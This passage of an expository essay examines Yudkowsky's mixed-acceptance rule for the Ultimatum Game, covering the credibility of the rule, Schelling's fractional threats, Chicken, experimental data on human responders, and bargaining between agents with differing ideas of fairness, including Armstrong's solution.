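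This rule requires the Responder to know more about the Proposer than a threshold does, because the Responder has to estimate the Proposer's attitude to risk, though its own doesn't affect the bound. Accepting low offers too often makes them profitable for the Proposer, while accepting them too seldom wastes money whenever one comes. A Responder who knew nothing about the Proposer's utility could be sure of deterring her only by never accepting a low offer, which is the threshold rule again.

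### The Proposer must believe the rule

After a $4 offer, a Responder who accepts gets $4, while one who follows the rule of accepting only some of the time gets $3.33 on average. So the Proposer may suspect that the Responder will always take the $4. An updateless agent would still follow the rule, for the same reasons that it pays the driver in Parfit's Hitchhiker, but the Proposer may be unsure that she is facing such an agent.

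With an exponent of 1.01, a Proposer who even slightly doubts that the Responder follows the rule can earn more from a low offer than from a fair one. Suppose she thinks that the Responder either follows the rule or accepts everything. A $1 offer then earns her more than $5 on average unless she is at least 99.3% sure that it follows the rule. With an exponent of 2, she needs to be only 64% sure for the fair offer to be better, and if the rule is instead to reject anything below $5, only 44% sure. The same arithmetic applies if she knows that some Responders accept everything. Yudkowsky's formula thus saves money in honest disagreements but leaves almost no room for doubt about whether the Responder follows it. When Proposers are likely to be sceptical, a Responder should choose an exponent larger than 1.01, even though this moves it back towards the threshold rule.

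A program can easily convince the Proposer if she can read its source code, but people have to find other ways. *Probabilistic Negotiation* describes how its writer, who managed a risk analytics team at a financial technology company, used a similar schedule to encourage a manager to give an accurate performance rating. The writer promised to stay with certainty after the highest rating, with 90% probability after an average one, 70% after a below-average one, and 50% after being put on a plan for poor performers. The rating was average, a ten-sided die came up 6, and the writer stayed.

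This was a weak test, because nobody knows what rating the manager would have given otherwise, but the story does show how hard it is to be believed. When a commenter asked whether the manager had watched the die roll, the writer said no, because a bad roll would have given the company early notice of a job search. The writer had offered to publish a hash of the seed for a random number generator, but the manager didn't think it necessary. The hash would have let the manager check the seed afterwards without being able to work it out beforehand. But the writer could still have picked a seed that gave a convenient result. A safer method would combine the seed with a number the manager chose after seeing the hash, so that neither controlled the result.

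Another commenter warned that in a company less used to quantitative risk, an employee who used the scheme could lose the trust of colleagues. People who don't recognise the calculation may see only someone threatening to leave.

### The Proposer must not foresee the draw

Keeping the random draw secret matters as much as making the rule known. Suppose that offers can be any amount, including fractions of a cent, and that the Responder draws a number U at random between 0 and 1 and accepts if U is no more than the simple bound of 5/s. Suppose also that the Proposer knows this rule and can foresee U.

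If U is going to be 0.8, the Responder will accept any offer that leaves her up to 5/0.8, or $6.25. She keeps exactly $6.25. If U is going to be 0.5 or less, the Responder will accept anything, even an offer of zero, and she keeps the whole $10. Her average take is

10 · ½ + ∫ (5/u) du = 5 + 5 · ln 2 ≈ 8.47

where the integral runs from ½ to 1 and ln is the natural logarithm. The Responder gets the remaining $1.53. It never rejects an offer, because she never makes one that it is about to reject. With a threshold of $5 it would have got $5 from the same Proposer, since a threshold involves no draw to foresee. If the Responder made a separate draw for every possible offer, she could do better still by searching for the greediest offer whose draw came out in her favour.

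*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* makes this distinction in general terms, between mixed-strategy simulation, in which a player learns the probabilities of the other player's actions, and pure-strategy simulation, in which she learns the action itself. If a robot plays rock-paper-scissors with an internal random number generator, learning that it plays each move a third of the time doesn't help its opponent, but learning its next move lets her win every game. Mixed acceptance works against a Proposer who can carry out mixed-strategy simulation but not pure-strategy simulation.

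The Responder should also wait for the offer before drawing U. In the same example, the robot's owner could choose at random between three simpler robots, one that always plays rock, one that always plays paper and one that always plays scissors. The overall probabilities would be unchanged, but even an opponent who can learn only probabilities would now know which move was coming, because the robot in front of her plays one move with certainty. Similarly, a Responder who draws U before the Proposer inspects it becomes an ordinary threshold Responder with a randomly chosen threshold, which the Proposer can read and match.

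The paper assumes that a simulator who is indifferent between several moves picks the one the simulated player likes best. It acknowledges in a footnote that this may be unrealistic, and adds that the simulated player could usually deal with a less friendly opponent by adjusting its probabilities a little. Yudkowsky's exponent is an adjustment of this kind.

One of the paper's theorems seems at first to count against mixed acceptance. It covers games in which one player can pay to simulate the other and learn their mixed strategy, and the other, like a Responder, sees her move before replying. In these games, the option to simulate never adds an equilibrium that both players prefer to every equilibrium they already had. In the proof, the second player replies as harshly as possible to every move except one. After that move, the second player takes so much that the simulator gets no more than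 she could have guaranteed herself anyway, so she has no reason to pay for the simulation.

However, the theorem allows the second player only Pareto-optimal replies, meaning those that no other reply would improve on for both players. Rejecting $1 gives both players nothing, while accepting gives them $9 and $1. The assumption therefore rules out rejecting any positive offer, and so rules out the mixed-acceptance rule. The theorem's conclusion would be unsurprising in the Ultimatum Game anyway, because the ordinary equilibria already share out the full $10, so no new one could make both players richer. The rule is meant to change how the money is split, which the theorem does not address.

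### From fractional threats to Chicken

The idea of punishing with the smallest probability that still deters is older than logical decision theory. The economist Schelling (1980) called it a "fractional threat" in *The Strategy of Conflict*, a book first published in 1960. In his model, one player threatens to harm both sides unless the other complies. Complying is worth 0 to the other player, defying the threat without punishment is worth 1, and defying it and being punished is worth −X. If the threatener punishes defiance with probability π, the threat deters when

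0 > (1 − π) − πX, which means π > 1/(1 + X)

Yudkowsky's bound follows from this formula. A Proposer thinking of offering $4 keeps $5 if she complies, $6 if she gets away with the low offer, and nothing if she is punished. On Schelling's scale, these payoffs become 0, 1 and −5, so X is 5. The Responder must therefore reject with a probability above 1/6, and so accept with a probability below 5/6.

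Schelling's reason for keeping the probability low also resembles Yudkowsky's. He observes that a threat hurts the person who made it when it fails, whereas a promise does so when it succeeds. If nothing could go wrong, threatening certain destruction would be no worse for the threatener than making a mild threat, because he would never have to carry it out. But the threatener may have misjudged what the other player wants, failed to make himself understood, or met someone who had already made a commitment. The smaller π is, the less harm these failures do.

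He also gives a reason to go above the minimum. His calculation assumes that opponents either have the expected preferences, like burglars who steal for money, or can't be deterred, like burglars who steal for fun. If their preferences vary more gradually, each increase in π deters a few more of them. A Responder facing a varied population of Proposers has the same reason to reject more often than the minimum requires.

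Schelling points out that chance only serves to make a large threat smaller. In his model, threatening a 50% chance of a punishment is much the same as threatening half the punishment for certain. The Responder needs a random draw because it can only accept the offer or destroy the entire sum. If it could accept $4 and burn $1 of the Proposer's $6, the Proposer would get $5 every time, and the Responder wouldn't need a random draw.

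On his 2016 page, Yudkowsky says he had suggested the rule in private discussion. He mentions no precedent for it but allows that one may well exist. In a 2013 post, he had already proposed that agents accept deals they consider unfair if the other side also does worse than at the fair split, but that proposal did not involve chance. The rule reached more readers through *planecrash*, a long work of web fiction in which children learn it as a lesson. They divide 12 instead of 10, so a child offered a 7:5 split accepts with a probability slightly below 6/7. The story doesn't give an exponent, and the children are told only to go a little further below the bound as offers get worse. *Probabilistic Negotiation* quotes the lesson as insisting that the children are not retaliating, since a low offer "could be an honest mistake". They reject some low offers so that neither side can gain by exaggerating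 its idea of what is fair.

The same calculation works in games with no sum to divide. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose that a crash is worth −100 to each, that a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 5 and the other gets −1, and that both get 0 if both swerve. They could toss a coin to decide who swerves, which would be worth 2 to each on average. If one driver refuses and insists on going straight, the other can swerve with a probability p low enough that the refusal doesn't pay:

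5p − 100(1 − p) ≤ 2

This allows p to be as high as 97.1%. If the second driver swerves 97% of the time, the first averages 1.85, which is less than the coin toss would have given. The second averages −3.97, which is worse than the −1 from always swerving but far better than the −100 from never swerving.

The second driver can give way so often only because a crash would be so bad for the first. If a crash were worth −10 to the first driver instead of −100, the limit on p would fall to 80%. The second driver, for whom a crash would still be worth −100, would then average −20.8 against an opponent who insisted on going straight.

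## Do people accept and reject offers in this way?

Yudkowsky compared the mixed-acceptance rule, which describes how a Responder should behave, with how people actually behave. He quoted acceptance rates of 96% for an offer of $5, 79% for $4, 45% for $3, 27% for $2 and 20% for $1. These figures match the second of two experiments in *Cognitive reflection predicts the acceptance of unfair ultimatum game offers* (Calvillo and Burgeno, 2015).

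The participants were 306 psychology students at California State University San Marcos, about four-fifths of them women. Each student played online as a Responder and replied to 20 offers for splitting $10, four at each value from $1 to $5. The instructions said that the offers came from 20 earlier participants. The students took part for course credit, and only a randomly selected group was paid according to their decisions.

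They also took a Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have wrong answers that come to mind quickly. One question asks for the price of a ball, given that buying it with a bat comes to $1.10 and that the bat is $1 dearer. Many people answer 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents. Yudkowsky gave separate acceptance rates for the 96 students with high scores. The rates are approximate because he read them off a graph. These students got at least 5 of the 17 questions right, which was high only compared with the average of about 4.

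The table compares both sets of rates, and the Proposer's average take under each, with the mixed-acceptance rule, using an exponent of 1.01.

| Offer | All students accept | High scorers accept | Rule accepts | Proposer's take, all students | Proposer's take, high scorers | Proposer's take, rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 96% | 99% | 100% | $4.80 | $4.95 | $5.00 |
| $4 | 79% | 92% | 83% | $4.74 | $5.52 | $4.99 |
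| $3 | 45% | 51% | 71% | $3.15 | $3.57 | $4.98 |
| $2 | 27% | 33% | 62% | $2.16 | $2.64 | $4.98 |
| $1 | 20% | 26% | 55% | $1.80 | $2.34 | $4.97 |

The students as a whole come close to the rule at $4, since a Proposer facing them would average slightly less from that offer than from an even split. This may be luck, because with a sample of this size the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 75% to 83%, in which case she would average between $4.50 and $4.98.

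The students' responses stop resembling the rule when offers fall below $4. Lowering the offer from $5 to $1 reduces the Proposer's average take by three cents under the rule, but by $3 against the students. Rejecting low offers more often than the rule prescribes also costs the students money. They average $1.35 from a $3 offer, compared with $2.14 under the rule.

Yudkowsky noticed the difference and called the human pattern more vengeful. He suggested that people may be giving the Proposer about as much, on average, as she tried to give them. A Responder who did this exactly would accept an offer of x dollars with probability x/(10 − x), which is 67% at $4, 43% at $3, 25% at $2 and 11% at $1. This rule fits the middle of the range well, but the students accepted offers of $4 and $1 more often than it predicts.

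He also said such severity might make sense because some Responders accept almost anything. Suppose most Responders accept $3 offers 70% of the time, so that the Proposer averages $4.90 from them. If more than one Responder in 14 accepts $3 offers 90% of the time instead, a Proposer who can't tell them apart does better by offering $3 than by offering $5. The others then have to reject more often to make up for the lenient ones.

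The students' figures allow a rough check of this idea. If the 20% who accepted $1 would accept everything, the remaining 80% could accept $3 offers up to 61% of the time before such offers became more profitable than an even split. They accepted only about 31%. The presence of lenient Responders would therefore justify the others in rejecting somewhat more often, but not nearly as often as the students did.

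The high scorers depart from the rule in the opposite direction at $4, accepting so many offers that a Proposer would average 57 cents more by offering $4 than by offering an even split. To remove that gain, they would have had to accept no more than 82.5% of $4 offers. So the students who were better at resisting a quick wrong answer did not come closer to making low offers unprofitable. Test scores explained only about 2% of the variation in acceptance, however, and high scorers tended to accept more offers of every size, including fair ones. Calvillo and Burgeno suggest that they may have understood the game better.

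### How much the procedure matters

In their first experiment, Calvillo and Burgeno showed each of 184 other students from the same pool a single offer of $2 out of $10. About 54% accepted, twice the rate for the same offer in the second experiment. At that rate, a Proposer would average $4.35 from the offer instead of $2.16, and she would average $4.98 under the rule.

One possible reason is that the $2 offers looked worse to students in the second experiment, who saw them mixed in with even splits. The first experiment is closer to the game that theorists describe, in which a Responder gets one offer and replies once. In that experiment, people still rejected $2 more often than the rule would, but by a much smaller margin. Both experiments may exaggerate how often people reject offers, because most of the students received no money. Calvillo and Burgeno point out that people turn down hypothetical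 offers more readily than real ones, and small sums more readily than large ones.

Much more evidence comes from economics classes, where teachers have students play the game on an online platform, usually without money at stake. Records from 2013 to 2017 cover about 10,500 offers in ten countries and regions. Responders again accepted larger offers more often, but the acceptance rate jumped at the even split. When a pair played only once, Responders were about 16 percentage points more likely to accept exactly half than expected from the trend just below half. They also took longer to answer a 49% offer (10.7 seconds on average) than an even one (7.1 seconds).

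Under the mixed-acceptance rule, a Responder always accepts a 50% offer and accepts a 49% offer 98% of the time. The students in these classes rejected offers just below 50% much more often than the rule does.

### Does anyone choose at random?

Even if the acceptance rates had matched the rule perfectly, they would not have shown that anyone follows it. A 45% acceptance rate for $3 could mean that every Responder accepts it with a probability of 45%, or that 45% of Responders always accept it and the rest never do.

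Fixed thresholds alone can produce all the acceptance rates in the second experiment. A group of 100 Responders could each have a lowest acceptable offer, which is $1 for 20 of them, $2 for 7, $3 for 18, $4 for 34 and $5 for 17, while the other 4 want more than half. They would accept each offer exactly as often as the students did, although none of them chooses at random.

If a Proposer meets one of these 100 people and knows nothing about them as individuals, she faces the same odds as if each one randomised. A varied population can therefore discourage low offers just as well as a population of randomisers. The difference matters only if the Proposer can learn each person's threshold and match it.

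The second experiment can help to separate the two possibilities, because every student saw each offer four times. If students chose at random each time, they would often give different answers to the same offer. Let m be the average acceptance rate for an offer and v the variance between students in the share of the four offers they accepted. The chance that two answers by the same student differ is then

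(8/3) · (m(1 − m) − v)

For $3 offers, m is 0.45 and the standard deviation is 0.42, so v is about 0.176 and the chance is about 19%. The table gives the results for all four low offers and, for comparison, how often answers would differ if every student followed the rule or if every student randomised independently at the group's average rate.

| Offer | If all followed the rule | If all randomised at the group's rate | Actual students |
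|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 28% | 33% | 10% |
| $3 | 41% | 50% | 19% |
| $2 | 47% | 39% | 10% |
| $1 | 49% | 32% | 4% |

Nearly every student either always accepted $1 or always rejected it. Under the rule, replies should become less predictable as offers get worse, but the students were most consistent about $1, the worst offer. They wavered most at $3, as one would expect if each had a rough limit and hesitated near it. In the classroom records, Responders took longest over offers that were accepted about as often as they were rejected, which also fits this explanation.

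The data give no reason to think that many people randomise their replies to deter low offers, but they don't prove that nobody does. People who reply to 20 offers in a row may try to be consistent for its own sake, and some of the students who gave mixed answers may have done so on purpose.

### Do people react to the split or to the Proposer?

LDT makes a clearer prediction about when people should reject offers than about how often. An LDT Responder rejects a low offer only if its policy could have influenced the offer, so it accepts any positive offer chosen by a random device.

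Blount (1995), in *When Social Outcomes Aren't Fair*, found that people were more willing to accept a small offer from a random device, or from a third party with no stake in the money, than from a person who stood to gain by it. LDT gives no definite answer in the third-party case, since the right response depends on whether the third party considered what the Responder would accept.

*A theory of reciprocity* (Falk and Fischbacher, 2006) describes a similar result from another experiment. When first movers chose their own actions, second movers strongly rewarded kind actions and strongly punished unkind ones. Both responses were significantly weaker when chance determined the same actions.

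In a second kind of test, a person always makes the offer, but the experimenter changes what else she could have offered. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior* (2003), found that Responders rejected identical offers at different rates depending on the Proposer's other options. Hinz and Nicklisch, in *Reciprocity Models Revisited* (2015), used a similar design with 427 University of Hamburg students as Responders. In each game the Proposer could keep 8 tokens and offer 2, or choose an alternative. Responders stated in advance which splits they would accept. Each token was worth two euros, and one pair in ten received the money from one randomly drawn game.

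The table shows how often Responders rejected the 8/2 split under five alternatives, with the Proposer's share first. The middle column shows how often a Responder would need to reject 8/2 to make it no more profitable for the Proposer than the alternative, assuming that the Responder always accepts the alternative. When the alternative is 7/3, for example, the Proposer can keep 7 for certain, so the Responder must reject 8/2 at least 12.5% of the time to bring the Proposer's average from it down to 7.

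| Alternative | Rejection needed to deter 8/2 | Actual rejection of 8/2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (both options are 8/2) | Rejecting gains nothing | 35% |
| 9/1 | Rejecting gains nothing | 32% |
| 7/3 | 12.5% | 55% |
| 5/5 | 37.5% | 57% |
| 3/7 | 62.5% | 48% |

LDT correctly predicts the main contrast. Responders rejected an 8/2 offer much more often when the Proposer could have offered an even split than when she had no choice. They were also fairly lenient when the only alternative was worse for them.

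The details fit less well. About a third of the Responders turned down 2 tokens when the Proposer had no other option, although no policy could have brought them more. Nearly as many turned down 2 tokens when 8/2 was the more generous of her two options. They also rejected 8/2 about equally often whether the alternative was 7/3 or 5/5, even though a much lower chance of rejection is enough to deter 8/2 when the alternative is 7/3. The 3/7 game is hard to judge, because deterring 8/2 there would mean holding out for 7 tokens, and a Responder who thinks 5 is fair might not try.

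Games with four options provide a sharper test. In one, the Proposer could choose 10/0, 9/1, 8/2 or 5/5, and 50% of Responders rejected 8/2. In another, she could choose 8/2, 7/3, 6/4 or 5/5, and 62% rejected 8/2. The best offer for the Responder is 5/5 in both games, so a Responder trying to get that offer should reject 8/2 equally often. Hinz and Nicklisch's Responders instead seem to have judged 8/2 more harshly when it was the worst option.

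### Inequality, intentions, noise and habit

Behavioural economists have several explanations for rejection that don't involve LDT. The simplest is inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal outcomes. Suppose that a Responder values an offer of x dollars at

x − α(10 − 2x)

where 10 − 2x is how far the Proposer comes out ahead and α measures how much this bothers the Responder. Rejecting is worth zero, so the Responder rejects $1 if α is above 1/8, $2 if it is above 1/3, $3 if it is above 3/4 and $4 if it is above 2. A population with different values of α would have a smooth acceptance curve, like the one Calvillo and Burgeno found.

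Inequity aversion can explain why some people reject an unequal split that nobody chose. In Hinz and Nicklisch's experiment, 107 of the 427 Responders refused 8/2 both when the Proposer had no alternative and when her alternative was 9/1. But the rejection rate for 8/2 ranges from 32% to 57% in the last table, whereas inequity aversion predicts the same rate in every row, because accepting 8/2 always leads to the same inequality.

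A second explanation is reciprocity, which means rewarding kind people and punishing unkind ones. In Falk and Fischbacher's model, as Hinz and Nicklisch apply it, the unkindness of an offer is the gap between the two players' payoffs (6 for an 8/2 split) multiplied by an intention factor. The factor is 1 if the Proposer could have offered more without ending up with less than the Responder. If she had no better offer to make, the factor is lower, by an amount that varies between Responders.

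Let ϑ be this factor and ρ the weight that a Responder puts on reciprocity. Rejecting 8/2 costs the Responder 2 and takes 8 away from the Proposer, so the Responder rejects when

ρ · 6ϑ · 8 > 2, which means ρϑ > 1/24

When the alternative is 3/7, the Proposer has an excuse for not choosing it, since it would have left her 4 behind. The model then lowers ϑ from 1 to 1 − 4/6, or one-third, except for Responders whose own minimum is higher. It therefore predicts that rejection is equally common when the alternative is 7/3 or 5/5, less common when it is 3/7, and least common when the Proposer had nothing better to offer, which is the order in the table.

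The model does worse with four options. It predicts the same rejection rate in the two games described above, because an even split was available in both, but the actual rates were 50% and 62%. Hinz and Nicklisch suggest that people may compare an offer with the median of the offers the Proposer could have made. Falk and colleagues conclude from their own data that only models that include both intentions and distribution fit what people did.

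Rotemberg's *Minimally Acceptable Altruism and the Ultimatum Game* explains reciprocity differently. It supposes that people become angry at anyone who shows less than a minimum of altruism. If people differ in how altruistic they are, this can account for the results of both the Ultimatum Game and the dictator game, in which the other player has to accept whatever split the first one chooses. On this view, a low offer angers the Responder because it shows that the Proposer lacks altruism, so a low offer from a random device should not cause the same anger.

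In *Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game*, Yamagishi, Horita, Mifune and colleagues (2012) had the same participants play the Ultimatum Game, the dictator game, the Prisoner's Dilemma and a trust game. People who rejected unfair offers were no more generous or cooperative than others in the other games, which is evidence that rejecting and sharing don't both come from a general concern for fairness.

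Another possibility is that people care only about money but make mistakes, and make fewer of them when more is at stake. Economists call this quantal response. In a common version, a Responder accepts an offer of x dollars with probability

1/(1 + e^(−kx))

where k measures how carefully the Responder chooses. A Responder with k at zero tosses a coin, and one with a very high k almost always accepts. Since accepting any positive amount is better than rejecting it, the probability is never below 50%. Calvillo and Burgeno's students accepted $3, $2 and $1 less than half the time in the second experiment, so error alone cannot explain their choices. Combined with a dislike of unfair offers, it could explain why students wavered at $3 and why 4% of replies to an even split were rejections.

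Rejection may also be a habit. Most bargaining outside a laboratory is between people who will meet again, or whose acquaintances will hear what happened, and someone known to accept bad deals will be offered more of them. A person who has learned to refuse bad deals may keep refusing them in an anonymous game played only once. This could explain why some people reject offers that no policy could have improved.

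There is some evidence that experience shapes what people think is fair. Herz and Taubinsky found that buyers used to high market prices were more likely than buyers used to low ones to see high prices as fair. The classroom records may also reflect local customs. In regions where Proposers offered less, Responders tended to be more willing to accept an offer of a given size. But the comparison covers only ten regions, and the correlation of about −0.5 could easily be due to chance.

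If rejection is a habit or an angry reaction, people should reject more when they have less chance to think. In several experiments reviewed by Calvillo and Burgeno, responders rejected more unfair offers under time pressure, after losing sleep or after drinking alcohol, and fewer after a ten-minute delay. But other results suggest that rejecting money can itself take self-control. In one experiment, people became more willing to accept unfair offers when researchers used magnetic stimulation to disrupt a part of the brain associated with self-control.

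### Are people LDT agents?

Yudkowsky argued that people in these experiments behave much like rational agents who understand each other's algorithms. He acknowledged that they don't have this understanding. To explain the resemblance, he suggested that people may have learned from experience what kinds of agents they are likely to meet, or that evolution may have given them an instinct that works like an LDT policy.

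People do not behave like CDT agents who care only about money. This supports LDT less than it appears to, because CDT doesn't specify what an agent cares about. A CDT agent who dislikes inequality or enjoys punishing unkindness would also reject low offers. Rejection is evidence against CDT only if the Responder wants nothing except money, and the experiments on intentions give good reason to doubt that.

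The evidence also favours reciprocity where its predictions differ from LDT's. Reciprocity correctly predicts that people will react about equally to a missed 7/3 and a missed 5/5. Together with inequity aversion, it can explain why about a third of Responders reject a split that the Proposer could not change, whereas under LDT those rejections are mistakes.

A defender can reply that an instinct doesn't need to calculate correctly in every case. Anger at an unfair offer makes a person carry out a threat after it has failed, just as an updateless agent would, and people known to get angry may receive better offers. Evolution could have favoured anger for this reason even if it sometimes misfires in a laboratory. This is plausible, and it would make the psychological explanations compatible with Yudkowsky's. But if the instinct can be too harsh, misfire and ignore probabilities, acceptance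 rates are hardly evidence for or against this explanation. The argument then depends on whether such an instinct would have spread, which is a question for evolutionary models.

An experiment could separate the two accounts more directly by having the Proposer freely choose a low offer while believing that the Responder can't refuse it, and letting the Responder know that she believes this. She has shown the same greed as any other Proposer who makes that offer, so a Responder who punishes unkindness should reject it. But the Responder's policy couldn't have influenced her offer, so an LDT Responder should accept. In Hinz and Nicklisch's games, every Proposer who had a choice also knew that the Responder could refuse, so the results can't show whether Responders were reacting to the Proposer's choice or to her knowledge that they could refuse.

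## What happens when both players reason this way and disagree about what is fair?

An LDT Responder can get $9 from a CDT Proposer because she takes its policy as given and makes the offer that is best for her. An LDT Proposer would rather have the Responder take her policy as given. She could offer $1 regardless of the Responder's threshold, and a Responder that took this policy as given would accept. But if each player tries to make the other adapt, the Proposer offers $1, the Responder rejects anything below $9, and both get nothing.

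Philosophers discussed this difficulty before anyone had proposed LDT. In *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, Gibbard (1992) considers the rule of acting as if one chose first and the other player saw the choice before responding. In Chicken, two drivers who follow this rule both go straight and crash. Gibbard blames a confusion between two kinds of "if". A driver may reasonably think that if she is going to drive straight, the other driver expects it, since he can work out what is rational as well as she can. It doesn't follow that if she were to drive straight, he would have expected it and would swerve.

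A defender of LDT would accept that second thought only when the other driver really is predicting her algorithm and would respond by swerving. Prediction alone is not enough, because a driver whose policy is never to swerve can foresee exactly what she will do and still crash into her.

Players who can read each other's source code can fail in the same way. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, imagine two people whose AI assistants must agree on one of three slots for a meeting. Each person gets 3 from meeting in their own favourite slot, 1 from either of the others, and 0 from not meeting. Suppose each thinks the other has probably submitted a program that gives way only to a program that always insists on its own slot. Each then does best by submitting a program that always insists, so the assistants pick different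 slots and the meeting never happens.

A commenter on Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) describes the resulting dilemma in Chicken, using HawkBot, a program that always goes straight. Swerving for HawkBot gives other players a reason to become HawkBots, but a player who never swerves for it is in effect another HawkBot, and two HawkBots crash. Yudkowsky's answer is to limit how far or how often you give way, so that the other player doesn't gain by insisting.

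### Accepting a worse deal if the other side loses too

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, explains the idea with a four-round Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The players, here called Alice and Bob, know each other's source code, so they can make binding agreements. The table gives their totals and Alice's view of each outcome.

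| Outcome | Alice | Bob | Alice's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate in every round | 12 | 12 | Fair |
| Bob defects once, Alice never does | 9 | 14 | Refuses |
| A compromise | 10 | 11 | Accepts |
| Both defect in every round | 8 | 8 | Fallback if they can't agree |

Bob might offer to cooperate in three rounds if Alice cooperates in all four. This would give her 9, more than the fallback. She should still refuse, because if she were willing to accept, anyone who knew her code would offer her only this deal.

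Suppose Bob honestly thinks (11, 13) is the fair outcome. (The numbers are only illustrative, since in this game Bob can get at most 12⅔ when Alice gets 11.) If Alice agreed to it, she would reward people for adjusting their ideas of fairness in their own favour. But she can accept (10, 11) without doing so, because Bob gets less than the 12 he could have had by sharing her view. Bob can likewise accept it because Alice gets less than the 11 he thinks she deserves. Both prefer it to the fallback of (8, 8). They could reach it on average by a lottery with a 45% chance of (12, 12), a 20% chance of (9, 14) and a 35% chance of the fallback.

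In general, a player may accept an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would at the fair point. Yudkowsky suggests that each player list the outcomes it would accept, starting with the one it considers fair, with each outcome worse for both players than the one before. Alice's list might run (100, 100), (98, 99), (96, 98) and stop well above the fallback. Bob makes a similar list from his own fair point, and unless one of them has a very skewed idea of fairness, they should be able to agree on an outcome between their two fair points.

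A commenter on the post proposed that Alice accept (11, 13) with 80% probability. Bob would then average 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12, the same as if he had agreed with her, and Alice would average 10.4. Samin (2024) notes in *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* that this was nearly the later rule, and lacked only the small extra reduction that leaves Bob slightly worse off for insisting.

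### The Proposer's matching policy

The mixed-acceptance rule protects a Responder from low offers. A Proposer needs similar protection from high demands, and Yudkowsky suggests a policy that mirrors the Responder's. Suppose she thinks $5 each is fair and meets a Responder that accepts only $9. If she always gave in, Responders would have a reason to demand $9. She can instead offer $9 with a probability q that leaves the Responder no better off on average than a fair split would:

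9q ≤ 5, which means q ≤ 5/9, or about 55%

The rest of the time, the Proposer offers less and the Responder rejects it. At the maximum frequency of acceptable offers, the Responder averages $5 and the Proposer averages 56 cents. A Responder facing a $1 offer under the simple bound of 5/s also averages 56 cents. If the Responder accepted only $6 or more, the Proposer could offer $6 up to five times in six.

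She could also offer $5 every time and let this Responder turn it down. That would deter high demands just as well, but she would give up her 56 cents.

### A disagreement over one dollar

Both policies apply when two reasonable players disagree. Suppose the Proposer thinks a fair split is $6 for her and $4 for the Responder, while the Responder thinks $5 each is fair. Both are sincere, and the Proposer knows how the Responder will reply to every offer.

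If the Proposer offers what she thinks is fair, the Responder averages only $3.33. She thinks it deserves $4, so this punishes it more than her own idea of fairness requires. If she always conceded and offered $5, the Responder would get a dollar more than she thinks it deserves, and future Responders would learn that they can gain by demanding more.

She can bring the Responder's average to exactly $4 by sometimes conceding. Let q be the probability that she offers $5, and let the Responder accept $4 with the simple probability of 5/6. Then

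5q + 4 · (5/6) · (1 − q) = 4, which gives q = 0.4

| Proposer's policy | Proposer's average | Responder's average | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always offer $5 | $5.00 | $5.00 | $0.00 |
| Always offer $4 | $4.99 | $3.33 | $1.68 |
| Offer $5 40% of the time and $4 otherwise | about $5.00 | about $4.00 | about $1.00 |

With the third policy, the players fail to agree only when the Proposer offers $4 and the Responder rejects it. This happens 10% of the time, so they lose an average of $1 out of $10. This loss equals the size of their disagreement. The Proposer thinks she should have $6 and the Responder thinks it should have $5, which together is $1 more than the $10 available.

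The same thing happens with other claims. Let a be the amount the Proposer thinks she should keep and b the amount the Responder thinks it should get, where a + b is more than 10. The Responder accepts her preferred offer of 10 − a with probability (10 − b)/a. She concedes just often enough to give it 10 − a on average when

q · b + (1 − q) · (10 − a) · (10 − b)/a = 10 − a

The solution is q = (10 − a)/10, so the probability that she concedes equals the share of the sum she thinks the Responder deserves, regardless of how much the Responder demands. On average, she gets 10 − b, the Responder gets 10 − a, and together they lose a + b − 10.

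The Responder's acceptance probabilities depend only on the offer and its own idea of fairness, not on how the Proposer will respond to them, so the calculation doesn't lead to an endless regress.

The players lose little money when they disagree slightly about what is fair, and more as the disagreement grows. If each thinks it deserves $8, on average they lose $6 between them and get only $2 each.

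### Armstrong's solution

In the worked example, each player gets about what the other thinks it deserves. Stuart Armstrong, another writer on decision theory, had proposed this outcome directly in a comment on Yudkowsky's 2013 post. In his proposal, each player names a fair outcome for both, and each then receives the amount the other named for it.

In the four-round Prisoner's Dilemma, Alice thinks (12, 12) is fair and Bob thinks (11, 13) is. Each gets what the other thinks is fair for them, so Alice gets 11 and Bob gets 12. Both do better than they would with Yudkowsky's (10, 11). Armstrong argued that no solution could do better if neither player may get more than the other thinks fair. This solution also seems hard to exploit, because neither player's payoff depends on their own claim about what is fair.

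This independence is also the solution's main weakness. If the Responder thinks $5 each is fair, the Proposer gets $5 whether she says the Responder deserves $5, $4 or a cent. Her own payoff gives her no reason to be generous, so another commenter argued that a sensible player should expect the worst. The commenter imagined "pirates", who care first about their own payoff but break ties by choosing whatever is worse for the other player. A pirate Proposer would name a cent. She could also threaten to name a cent unless the Responder did her a favour, and carrying out the threat would not lower her payoff. Armstrong accepted that such blackmail was possible but thought every system was open to it.

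The commenter's remedy was Yudkowsky's rule that a player must do slightly worse the further it departs from what the other considers fair. Even a tiny penalty deters a pirate, who harms others only when doing so doesn't reduce its own payoff. The exponent of 1.01 in the mixed-acceptance rule provides such a penalty. Garrabrant's formal version of the idea, *Cooperative Oracles* (2017), includes an example with a steeper penalty, in which the most a player will let the other have falls by a tenth of a unit for every unit the player falls short of its own fair share.

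The 1.01 exponent hardly deters a Proposer with a grudge, though. In the worked example, claiming $6 instead of $5 costs her only about half a cent on average, while the Responder loses about a dollar.

Yudkowsky wanted a penalty for a different reason. If a few players accept bad deals and insisting on too much costs nothing against everyone else, each player does better by adopting the greedier idea of fairness. Suppose one Responder in 100 is content with $4 and the rest think $5 is fair. With no penalty, a Proposer who claims $6 averages $5.01 instead of $5. If Responders also raise their claims to $6 for the same reason, a typical pair loses $2, and each player gets $4. The half-cent penalty is too small to prevent this, because the Proposer gains a cent on average from the one lenient Responder.

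The commenter who described the pirates concluded that the penalty could shrink towards zero between agents who fully understand each other's algorithms, and should grow when they have less reason to trust each other.

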